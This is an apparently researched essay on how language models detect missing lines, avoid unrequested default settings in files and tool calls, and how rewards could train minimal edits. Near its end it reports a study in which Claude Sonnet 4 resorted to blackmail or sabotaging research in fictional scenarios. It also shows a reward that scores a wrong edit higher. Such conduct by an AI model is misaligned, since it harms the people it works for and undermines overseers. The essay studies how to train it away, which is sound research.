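Suppose a poem of 100 lines is missing 10, and a model lists 8 lines as missing, of which 6 are right. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.67. A model that copied out the whole poem would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.1 and its F1 0.18.

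Fu and colleagues tested 14 models. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

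Mixtral would have scored higher on the poems by copying them out in full. No model scored above 40.0% on pull requests, which are more like settings files than poems are. GPT-4o almost matched Claude on pull requests but was far behind on numbers, so code changes seem to be difficult for partly different reasons than the other texts. The researchers removed only lines that were unique among the changes, so repeated lines don't explain the difficulty.

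Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, especially in poems and number sequences. Fu and colleagues suspect that a long gap is easier because the model can keep reciting the original until it reaches a line that is still there, whereas scattered gaps keep interrupting it. If an agent deletes one pinned timeout from a long file, that single missing line is probably hard for a model to detect.

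Letting models reason before answering raised scores by only 7.9% and used about 8,000 extra tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The average prompt, including both versions of the text, was only 5,000 tokens long.

### Added lines are easier to find

Fu and colleagues also tested whether three of the models could find lines added from a Harry Potter dataset. The models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests. On average, scores were 56.9% lower when the models had to find removed lines instead.

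Newer models also find additions more reliably than omissions, even when the additions are less conspicuous than a sentence about Harry Potter in computer code. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used invented code changes in pull requests and invented clauses in contracts, and focused on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku. All three found nearly all the lines added to pull requests, but the paper describes scores for finding omissions as "far from ceiling".

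A model that reviews another agent's edits by comparing the file before and after should find an unrequested `timeout: 30` fairly easily, because it is an added line. It is more likely to miss the deletion of a pinned `timeout: 30`, because it has to notice an omission. The prompts in both experiments specified what kind of change to look for, though, and a reviewer in ordinary use may get no such hint. A text diff shows both kinds of change equally well, so an agent that can run one doesn't need to rely on its own reading.

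### Why a gap might be hard to see

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in *attention*, the mechanism that lets a language model relate one part of a text to another. For each token it processes, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, q. It compares q with a similar list, called a key, for each token it can attend to. The weight it gives to token i is

wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

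where kᵢ is the key of token i and d is the length of the lists. The sum covers only tokens that are in the text. A missing line has no tokens and therefore no keys, so the model can't give it any weight.

In AbsenceBench, the removed line has attention keys in the original version, but nothing marks its place in the copy. To find the omission, the model has to establish that a line in the original matches no line in the copy.

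To test the idea, the researchers marked each missing line in the copy with either the words "missing line" in angle brackets or a row of ten underscores. Averaged over both markers and three models, scores rose by 35.7% in relative terms. With the worded marker, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning went from 35.7% to 64.9% on pull requests, a relative increase of 82%.

The result fits the attention hypothesis but doesn't prove it. A marker gives the model something to attend to, but it also shows exactly where to look, which would help a human reader too. Even with markers, the best score on pull requests was 64.9%, so gaps can't be the only difficulty.

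Tong and colleagues also tried putting a space after the first character of some words. In pull requests, the more words they split, the better all three models became at finding missing lines. The same lines were missing each time, so the difficulty probably comes partly from how models divide long names in code into tokens.

If markers do help models notice gaps, some file formats may be easier for agents than others. An explicit null, or a comment such as `# timeout: not set`, puts text where there would otherwise be none. This is a guess based on experiments with poems and pull requests. Null would also be a bad marker in a program that treats it as an instruction to delete.

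The models in these studies are old. The website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still lists the original 14 models, and Tong and colleagues' three main models date from 2025. Nobody seems to have published comparable scores for the leading models of late 2026. Newer reasoning models' scores are hard to predict, because reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.2 on contracts but usually didn't help Gemini 3.0 Flash. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to current agents. The finding that omissions are harder than additions has better support, because it held across two generations of models.

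### Omissions without an exact original

An agent often has no earlier copy of a file to compare with. Medical notes are closer to this situation because they use different words from the conversations they record. *One note in three* (2026) examined consultation notes written by three AI systems, and reports how well other models judged such notes after reading the transcript. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but 0.50 to 0.63 for notes with missing content.

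Its companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), adopts Fu and colleagues' explanation and points out that markers can't help here, because anyone who could place one correctly would already know what was missing.

Having a model list the important facts from the consultation and then check the note for each one helped somewhat. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean ones. A single prompt written by an automatic optimiser caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The optimiser had arrived at the same method without anyone suggesting it. Both approaches still missed most of the notes with an omission.

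Missing settings should be easier to detect, because many programs come with a schema that lists every setting, and a script can report which ones have no entry in the file. But an agent still has to decide what to do about them. A missing timeout in a settings file is usually fine, whereas a missing drug allergy in a medical note is a mistake. An agent that treats the schema as a form to complete will fill every gap it finds.

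### Inventing values that the user left out

Several studies give a model an incomplete request to test whether it understands that a value is missing. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) took questions that a model could answer by calling a tool and rewrote some to leave out a detail the tool requires. For instance, someone might ask for a flight to Lisbon without giving a date. The model then had to choose between answering directly, calling the tool, asking for the missing detail and saying that it couldn't help.

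The publicly available models tested chose correctly 43% to 51% of the time across all question types. Larger models weren't reliably better, since the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 did slightly worse than the 7-billion-parameter one. The models often called the tool when they should have asked a question.

In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency when they tested 17 models in English, French and Spanish. They altered requests in several ways, such as adding irrelevant details or giving a weight in the wrong unit. Accuracy fell most when they left out a required detail, because models tended to invent it instead of not making the call.

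These studies concern values that the tool needs, so a model that lacks one should ask for it. When an optional setting is unset, the agent usually shouldn't invent a value and needn't ask for one. A model could learn to ask for every missing date and still write out a default timeout that it could have left unset. A habit of inventing required values could plausibly carry over to optional ones, but these experiments don't test that. A strict tool schema can also blur the difference between required and optional values by making every field required.

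### Extra parameters in tool calls

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, sorted models' mistakes in tool calls into five types. One type they measured, "redundant information", is closer to an unrequested default, because the model sets a valid parameter that the user never mentioned. For example, a user asks for a list of restaurants, and the model limits the search to ten results. The call works, but the user may not see every restaurant.

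The researchers collected 600 correct runs from each of four models. They then changed the inputs in 15 ways, such as removing descriptions from a tool's documentation or details from the user's request, and compared the new calls with the original ones.

| Model | Calls with redundant parameters, lowest to highest across the 15 disturbances |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.5% to 12.5% |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 0.2% to 9.2% |
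| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% to 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 0.8% to 3.5% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo added the most when the documentation no longer described the required parameters. ToolLLaMA-v2 reached its highest rate when only the order of the descriptions changed.

These percentages don't measure how often an agent writes out a default, because they count every extra parameter, whatever its value. For example, a limit of ten is an explicit default only if the search tool already returns ten results by default, in which case adding it changes nothing today. If the tool's default is fifty, the added limit leaves out forty restaurants. The percentages also come from altered inputs and from models that are now very old.

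Newer models still have trouble getting every parameter right. *Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,022 calls to cloud networking services, graded into five levels of difficulty. A call is harder if its parameters are deeply nested, if one parameter determines which others are valid, or if a value must come from an earlier call's output.

The main score is *exact match*, which requires the model's parameters to be identical to those in a reference answer. With three examples to learn from, GPT-5.4 got 41.3% of the test calls exactly right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 34.5%. Most individual fields were correct, with GPT-5.4 reaching an F1 of 80.9% for single fields, but one wrong field is enough to fail a call. In an audit of seven leading models, only 2.1% of failed calls broke the tool's schema, so checking calls against the schema would have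 missed almost all the mistakes.

Exact-match scoring can detect a presence flip. If the reference is `{"log_level": "debug"}`, a call that also contains `"timeout": 30` fails. But Yu and colleagues don't report extra fields separately from missing or wrong fields.

One of their repair methods keeps the values the model wrote and only decides which fields to drop. With a version of Qwen3-14B they trained for the task, this raised exact match from 35.8% to 44.4% on 293 test calls, a net gain of 25 calls. Since the method can only remove fields, the calls it repaired must have been correct except for extra fields. Extra fields therefore caused at least 13% of that model's failures. Some of those fields may have been harmless defaults, and larger models may add fewer.

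### What the Berkeley leaderboard can detect

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calls, accepts any of several values for some fields, as Yu and colleagues note. This is sensible when a user's request allows different calls, but it can hide a presence flip.

Suppose a tool has an optional timeout with a default of 30, and the user asks only for a new log level. What the leaderboard can detect depends on what the answer key accepts:

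| Answer key accepts | Call without a timeout | Call with `"timeout": 30` |
|---|---|---|
| Only a missing timeout | Correct | Wrong |
| Only 30 | Wrong | Correct |
| Either | Correct | Correct |

The last rule would give the same score to a model that never writes defaults and one that always does. It checks only whether two calls are equal now, which is reasonable for testing whether a call works.

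BFCL also has multi-turn tasks, where it checks the state of a simulated system after the model's calls. This check detects the extra timeout only if the simulation records which settings someone has specified. If it stores only the effective values, the timeout is 30 whether or not the model specified it.

Another limit, according to Ross and colleagues, is that when a request lacks necessary information, BFCL checks only whether the model makes a call, not what it does instead. A model that asks a useful question would therefore get the same credit as one that makes up an answer without calling the tool.

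### Damage over many edits

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested how well models preserve a document while editing it. Their benchmark covers 52 kinds of work, including programming, accounting and music notation. Each task pairs an edit with its reverse, so a perfect editor would end up with the original document. For example, a model splits an organisation's accounts into files by type of expense, then merges the files back in date order.

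The researchers ran ten of these pairs in a row and scored how much of the original content remained:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% |

About 80% of the damage came from occasional edits that each lowered the score by at least ten points, while many other edits left the document almost intact. The damage was greater in larger documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents with about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9% of those with about 10,000.

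These models rewrote the files in full. Giving four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and running code didn't help, and GPT 5.4's final score fell to 68.3%. But the tools were basic, and the models often still wrote out whole files by hand, so the result isn't evidence against a tool that replaces one exact line.

A request to change the log level should do much less damage than these figures suggest, because the tasks involved restructuring whole documents, and models did worse at that than at local changes. Results also varied by subject. After 20 edits, 17 of the 19 models preserved at least 98% of Python code.

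The researchers divided the damage into deletion, where the document had fewer elements than before, and corruption, which covered everything else. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly corrupted it. Any points lost because of an extra setting would count as corruption, along with those lost to wrong numbers and garbled text.

A model that writes out the default for a setting left unset might not lose any points. The scoring compares meaning, so 200 grams of butter and 0.2 kilograms count as the same. Similarly, a scorer that filled in defaults before comparing settings files would treat a missing timeout and `timeout: 30` as identical when the default is 30.

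### Which ability each study tests

| Study | Ability tested | Would an unrequested explicit default affect the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues; Tong and colleagues | Noticing | The models compare texts and don't edit them |
| *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* | Noticing, without an exact original | The models judge notes and don't edit them |
| Ross and colleagues | Understanding that a required value is missing | No, only the type of response counts |
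| Le Jeune and colleagues | Understanding that a required value is missing | Possibly, because the checks include extra arguments |
| Xiong and colleagues | Leaving unmentioned values out of a new call | Yes, as redundant information |
| Yu and colleagues | Filling in a new call correctly | Yes, if the reference leaves the field out |
| Laban and colleagues | Reproducing a document through edits | Only if the scorer distinguishes unset from default |

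Two studies of new calls would penalise a model for adding an extra default, but neither involves editing an existing file. To leave a field out of a new call, the model needs some understanding of which values are needed, but it has no previously unset field to preserve.

Laban and colleagues' method could measure presence flips directly if the agent changed a log level and then restored it in files with many unset settings, and the scorer compared the stored entries instead of their meaning. Making the same edits both by rewriting the whole file and by replacing a single line would also help separate the model's mistakes from the tool's.

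## Can models be trained to leave unset settings unset?

Researchers have trained models to make smaller edits when they fix bugs, which is the closest existing work to training them to leave unset settings unset. A model that has learned to change only the faulty line of a program might also stop adding a timeout when it changes a log level. But most of these training methods reward small edits, so they may do little to discourage an agent from writing out a default, which takes very few characters.

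### Unnecessary edits in bug fixes

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, inserted one or two small errors into each of 400 short Python functions, such as replacing `<=` with `<`. Because they had made the errors themselves, they knew the smallest fix for each function. This fix changes a single token (here a name, number, operator or punctuation mark in the code) in half the functions, and never touches more than two lines.

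Models often changed far more code than the fix needed. To correct one faulty line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, most of them checks and conversions that nobody had asked for. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

To measure this, let C be the faulty code, G the known fix and M the model's repair. The distance d between two versions is the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. The *excess edit distance* is

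e(M) = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

An excess of 0 means the model's edit is as small as the known fix. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs, and when a majority found one repair easier to review, it had the smaller excess 94.8% of the time. A large excess doesn't always mean the model did something wrong, since 17 of 100 bulky repairs in a separate check were valid alternative fixes.

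Among the 530 bulkiest repairs from five leading models, 64.2% added validation, checks or fallbacks. An agent that writes out `timeout: 30` as a precaution may have the same habit, although the experiment didn't involve settings.

### Asking for a smaller edit

The simplest remedy is an instruction. Zhu and colleagues added a clause asking the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible" and compared the results across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of repairs that passed all the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort improved from 0.299 to 0.159. Claude Opus 4.7 had little room to improve, since its excess was already about 0.07.

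More specific instructions can work better. With Qwen3-14B, the general clause reduced the excess from 0.123 to 0.074, while a limit of three edited lines reduced it to 0.024.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found that instructing models to make minimal edits helps but still leaves many unnecessary edits. It measures precision, roughly the share of a model's edited lines that were needed to fix the bugs. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76.1% of tasks, but its precision was only 39.7% with the instruction and below 20% without it. On a harder set of longer bugs, GPT-5.5 passed 84.3% of tasks with a precision of 60.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 77.8%. Letting models try again after seeing test results helped them pass more tests but didn't make their edits more precise.

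### Four ways to train for minimal edits

Zhu and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make minimal repairs. They compared four methods:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce the known minimal fixes.
- *Rejection-sampled fine-tuning* has the model write eight repairs for each bug, and trains it on the three smallest that work.
- *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the model to prefer the smallest working repair over the largest.
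- *Reinforcement learning* has the model write 16 repairs for each bug, scores them all, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The reward for reinforcement learning was 0.1 − e(M) if the repair passed the tests and −0.2 if it failed. A working repair as small as the known fix therefore scored 0.1. A working repair with an excess, e(M), above 0.3 scored less than a repair that failed the tests.

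The researchers tested each model on the kinds of error it was trained on and on 20 others. They also ran each model on LiveCodeBench, a test of general coding ability, on which the original model had scored 32.6%.

| Method | Passed, familiar errors | Passed, unfamiliar errors | Excess, unfamiliar errors | General coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
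| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to reverse particular errors rather than to edit sparingly. Its excess on unfamiliar errors was low, but that figure covers only the repairs that worked, which were fewer than half. Reinforcement learning was the only method that made edits small on unfamiliar errors without reducing general coding ability. The edit penalty was essential, because rewarding the model only for passing the tests left an excess of 0.189.

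The preference also carried over to another programming language. On real bugs from Java projects, training reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's excess from 0.114 to 0.060, and the share of bugs it fixed fell from 7.4% to 7.0%. For a 14-billion-parameter version, the excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074 and the success rate from 14.9% to 14.5%. These success rates are low, so the edit sizes describe only the few bugs the models could fix.

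Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, found the same danger in rewarding correctness alone. They counted a repair as precise if it passed the tests and changed no more lines than the known fix required. For Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model in two ways:

| Training | Passed the tests | Passed with a precise repair |
|---|---|---|
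| None | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness only | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward for correctness and small edits | 68.7% | 68.1% |

With the correctness-only reward, the model solved more tasks and rewrote much more code to do it. Adding a penalty for large edits removed almost all the unnecessary changes without reducing the number of bugs fixed. The benefit again carried over between Python and Verilog, in both directions.

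### Whether reinforcement learning is the better method

Other experiments are more favorable to supervised fine-tuning than the gap between 45.8% and 78.2% suggests. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) trained six Qwen3 models to call tools. When the training and test data came from the same collection, supervised fine-tuning did best in 15 of 18 comparisons. When they came from different collections, reinforcement learning did best in 29 of 54, but its average lead over supervised fine-tuning was less than one percentage point.

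Part of the difference may come from the fine-tuning method. Laskar and colleagues trained an adapter, a small add-on to the model, which did better than retraining all the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model. Zhu and colleagues retrained all the weights in their main comparison. The training examples and objective matter too. *PAFT* (2026) supplemented supervised fine-tuning with an explicit objective of preserving unchanged code. It fixed more bugs than the standard method in all six settings tested, and its edits were up to 32.6% smaller.

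For settings, then, it would be premature to rule out supervised fine-tuning. A more basic question is what either method should reward.

### What the code-editing reward would teach about settings

Suppose a settings file has 400 tokens and the user asks for a new log level, which replaces one of them. The correct edit has a distance of 1/400, or 0.0025. If the agent also writes out a default timeout that takes five tokens, it has changed six tokens in a file that now has 405, so the distance is 6/405, or about 0.0148. The excess over the correct edit is about 0.012, which lowers Zhu and colleagues' reward from 0.1 to about 0.088.

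The penalty for the same line depends heavily on the length of the file:

| Length of the original file | Excess from the extra default | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 0.108 | −0.008 |
| 400 tokens | 0.012 | 0.088 |
| 4,000 tokens | 0.001 | 0.099 |

But an unwanted timeout does the same harm in a file of ten lines as in one of a thousand.

For some requests, the wrong edit would earn a higher reward than the correct one. Suppose the 400-token file sets the timeout to 45 and the user asks to reset it. The correct edit deletes the entry, which removes five tokens. An agent that replaces 45 with the default of 30 changes only one token, so its excess is 1/400 − 5/400 = −0.01. If the tests check only current behaviour, both edits pass, and the correct edit scores 0.10 while the explicit default scores 0.11.

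A similar case can arise among the unfamiliar errors in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Python's `enumerate` function numbers the items in a list, starting from 0 by default. One kind of error adds an argument that makes it start from 1, as in `enumerate(items, 1)`. A model can repair this by deleting the argument or by changing the 1 to a 0. The second repair writes out the default, passes the same tests and changes fewer tokens. This kind of error was only in the test set, so it didn't affect the training.

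Counting lines relative to the known fix avoids the problem with long files. An edit that changes the log level and adds a timeout is imprecise by Ke and colleagues' strict criterion, however long the file is, because it changes two lines where one was enough. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* would give it a precision of 50%. But neither measure would penalize replacing 45 with 30, since that also changes a single line.

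Precision can also penalise setting a default explicitly, even when the user asked for it. Tests determine which edits the benchmark counts as necessary. If a user asks an agent to explicitly set the timeout to its current default, the program passes the same tests with or without the new line, so the benchmark would count the requested edit as unnecessary.

### How training can amplify a small difference

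A gap of 0.012 may still be enough to train on, because many reinforcement learning methods compare answers within a group. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same request, and training makes an answer more or less likely according to how it compares with the others. The version that Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, used to train models to call tools calculates an *advantage* for each answer:

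Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + η)

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, μ is the group's mean reward, σ is its standard deviation, and η is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at the log-level edit in the 400-token file, and four of them add the default timeout. The table shows the advantages if all 16 attempts work, and if one of the other 12 fails:

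| Group | Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 work | Log level only | 0.100 | +0.003 | +0.58 |
| All 16 work | Extra timeout | 0.088 | −0.009 | −1.73 |
| One fails | Log level only | 0.100 | +0.022 | +0.30 |
| One fails | Extra timeout | 0.088 | +0.010 | +0.13 |
| One fails | Failed edit | −0.200 | −0.278 | −3.86 |

If every attempt works, dividing by the standard deviation turns a tiny gap in reward into a strong push against the extra timeout. The result would be the same in a 4,000-token file, because the division cancels out the size of the gap. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two, normalised GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference.

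A single failed edit changes this by lowering the mean reward enough to put the attempts with an extra timeout above average. Training then reinforces them too, though less than the clean ones. If all 16 attempts add the same timeout, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the group.

The division also amplifies differences that don't matter. If four attempts change one word in a comment and the other 12 don't, the four get the same strong push as the attempts with an extra timeout did. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division improved results when rewards were noisy. Zhu and colleagues describe using the group's mean as the baseline and don't mention dividing by the standard deviation, so their training may not have amplified differences this way.

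Ke and colleagues limit the influence of failed attempts differently. They apply the edit penalty only when enough answers in the group are correct, and calculate it by comparing the correct answers with one another. With their best settings, the clean edits in the example would score about 0.98 and the edits with an extra timeout about 0.96, whatever the length of the file. Another option is to score correctness and unrequested entries separately and normalise each score on its own, as *GDPO* (2026), short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, does with multiple rewards.

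### Training on presence itself

No published study appears to have trained a model to preserve unset settings when editing an existing file. In two related tasks, however, researchers have trained models to judge whether a value is present.

The first is calling a tool. Part of Qian and colleagues' reward compares the argument names in the model's call with those in a reference call, dividing the number that appear in both calls by the number that appear in either. If the reference contains only `log_level` and the model also supplies `timeout`, this part of the score falls from 1 to 1/2. The overall correctness reward, which runs from −3 to 3, falls from 3 to 2, even if the timeout equals the default. The penalty again shrinks as the call gets longer. With nine correct arguments and one extra, the model loses only about 0.05.

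Laskar and colleagues' reward also penalises extra arguments. Both rewards depend on the reference calls, so if a reference contains a needless default, training teaches the model to write it. Both rewards also apply to new calls, not edits to an existing file.

The second task is older. Booking systems record what a customer has asked for, such as a hotel's area and price range. *Transferable Multi-Domain State Generator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a model with a component that learns to put each item into one of three classes: the customer hasn't mentioned it, the customer doesn't care, or the customer has given a value. The survey *Do you follow me?* (2022) defines "don't care" as having no preference and "none" as not having specified anything. A model could make this distinction well when reading a conversation and still add defaults to a file.

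### A direct measure of unrequested changes

A measure designed for settings could count how many changed from unset to set, or the reverse, regardless of the size of the edit. The following is an illustration, not a published method.

Let S be the set of settings that a program accepts, and R the settings that the user's request covers. Give each setting one of three states: absent, null or present with a value. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting structured data, already scores these three states separately. The measure is the share of settings outside the request whose state changed:

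F = (number of settings in S but not in R whose state changed) / (number of settings in S but not in R)

Suppose a program has 51 settings and the user asks for a new log level. The file sets five of the other 50 and leaves 45 unset. If an agent also adds a timeout and a retry limit, it has changed two of the 50, so F is 4%. If it instead rewrites the file and loses all five existing values, F is only 10%, which makes a disastrous edit look fairly minor.

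Separate figures for the two directions are more informative. The first agent made 4.4% of the unset settings explicit, and the second deleted all of the explicit ones. The direction also matters because models are worse at detecting missing lines than added ones, as AbsenceBench showed. Reporting how many edits contain any unrequested change would also help, since one extra line can restore a credential that an administrator had removed.

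The measure has to cover every layer, because otherwise an agent could write the default into the user's personal settings and still get a perfect score for the project file. The agent also needs a tool that saves only what the model specifies, or the measure will count defaults added by the tool as the model's errors.

F doesn't measure whether the model gave the right values, and it weights every unrequested change equally. A second test can check what the edited file does.

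### Changing the defaults after the edit

The second test changes the program's defaults after the agent has finished:

1. The agent edits the file while the default timeout is 30.
2. The tester runs the program and checks that the requested change works.
3. The tester changes the default to 10, runs the program again and compares its behaviour with that of a correctly edited file.
4. The tester restores the default, adds a timeout of 60 in a lower layer and makes the same comparison.

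The new defaults must differ from any value the agent is likely to have written. If the default moved from 30 to 45 and the agent had written 45, the test would not detect the mistake.

The tasks also need to include users who want the default pinned. Otherwise a model could get full marks by never writing a default, and by deleting any that it found. Four tasks are enough to show the problem:

| Request | Timeout entry before the edit | Correct timeout after the default becomes 10 | Agent that always removes defaults | Agent that always writes them |
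|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the log level | None | 10 | 10 | 30 (wrong) |
| Reset the timeout | 45 | 10 | 10 | 30 (wrong) |
| Change the log level and keep today's timeout after updates | None | 30 | 10 (wrong) | 30 |
| Change the log level | 30, pinned on purpose | 30 | 10 (wrong) | 30 |

A model that follows any one fixed habit gets two of the four cases right. To do better, it has to read the request and the existing file. The wording of the requests should vary so that the model can't just look for the word "pin". For example, a request for reproducible results also calls for written defaults.

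This test could also improve the training reward. Under Zhu and colleagues' formula, an unwanted default lowers the reward by about 0.012 in a 400-token file. If an edit also had to behave correctly after the default changed, the extra timeout would make it fail, and its reward would drop from 0.1 to −0.2. This penalty would be about 24 times as large and wouldn't depend on file length. Replacing 45 with 30 in response to a reset request would fail too, so the reward would no longer favour it.

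A model trained this way might still learn patterns specific to the test programs. The tester should therefore keep some programs and file formats out of training, as Zhu and colleagues did with some kinds of error.

### Training on reasons or on cases

A developer could train a model on thousands of correct edits, or on explanations of why an unset setting should usually stay unset. Anthropic compared similar approaches for a much more serious problem in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The study used fictional scenarios where a model could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail or sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 used such means in 22% of cases.

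The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios that closely resembled the test and in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant behaved no better in these examples than in the first set, but it explained its behaviour, and the rate fell to about 3%.

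In a different set of conversations, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of this advice matched the best result from the scenarios that resembled the test, which had taken about 85 million, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered, since the rate was 19% without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution.

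Teaching a model the reasons for an edit might be especially useful for settings because the right action varies. A model trained only on edits that leave the timeout unset may leave it unset even when a user wants it pinned. If the model has learned why the entry matters, it has the information it needs to handle requests to pin the timeout as well as requests to leave it unset.

But blackmail is very different from writing a line in a settings file. A model may already know that blackmail is wrong and need training to act on it, whereas an agent may write out a default because it has never considered how that differs from leaving the setting unset. The better answers in Anthropic's experiment may also have differed in more than the reasons they gave. And training on principles doesn't always carry over to new situations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports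 early negative results from training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The effects tended to disappear after later reasoning training, and they didn't extend to more realistic tests of chats and agents. These results are more relevant to training on documents than to training on advice conversations like Anthropic's.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether explaining the reasons for leaving settings unset teaches models more than examples alone. One model would train on 1,000 correct edits, and another on the same edits with a sentence explaining why each untouched setting stayed as it was. A third would train on the edits with an equally long sentence that only described the edit, to check whether any extra text helps. The tests would then cover unfamiliar file formats, requests to pin a default, and defaults that change after the models finish editing.
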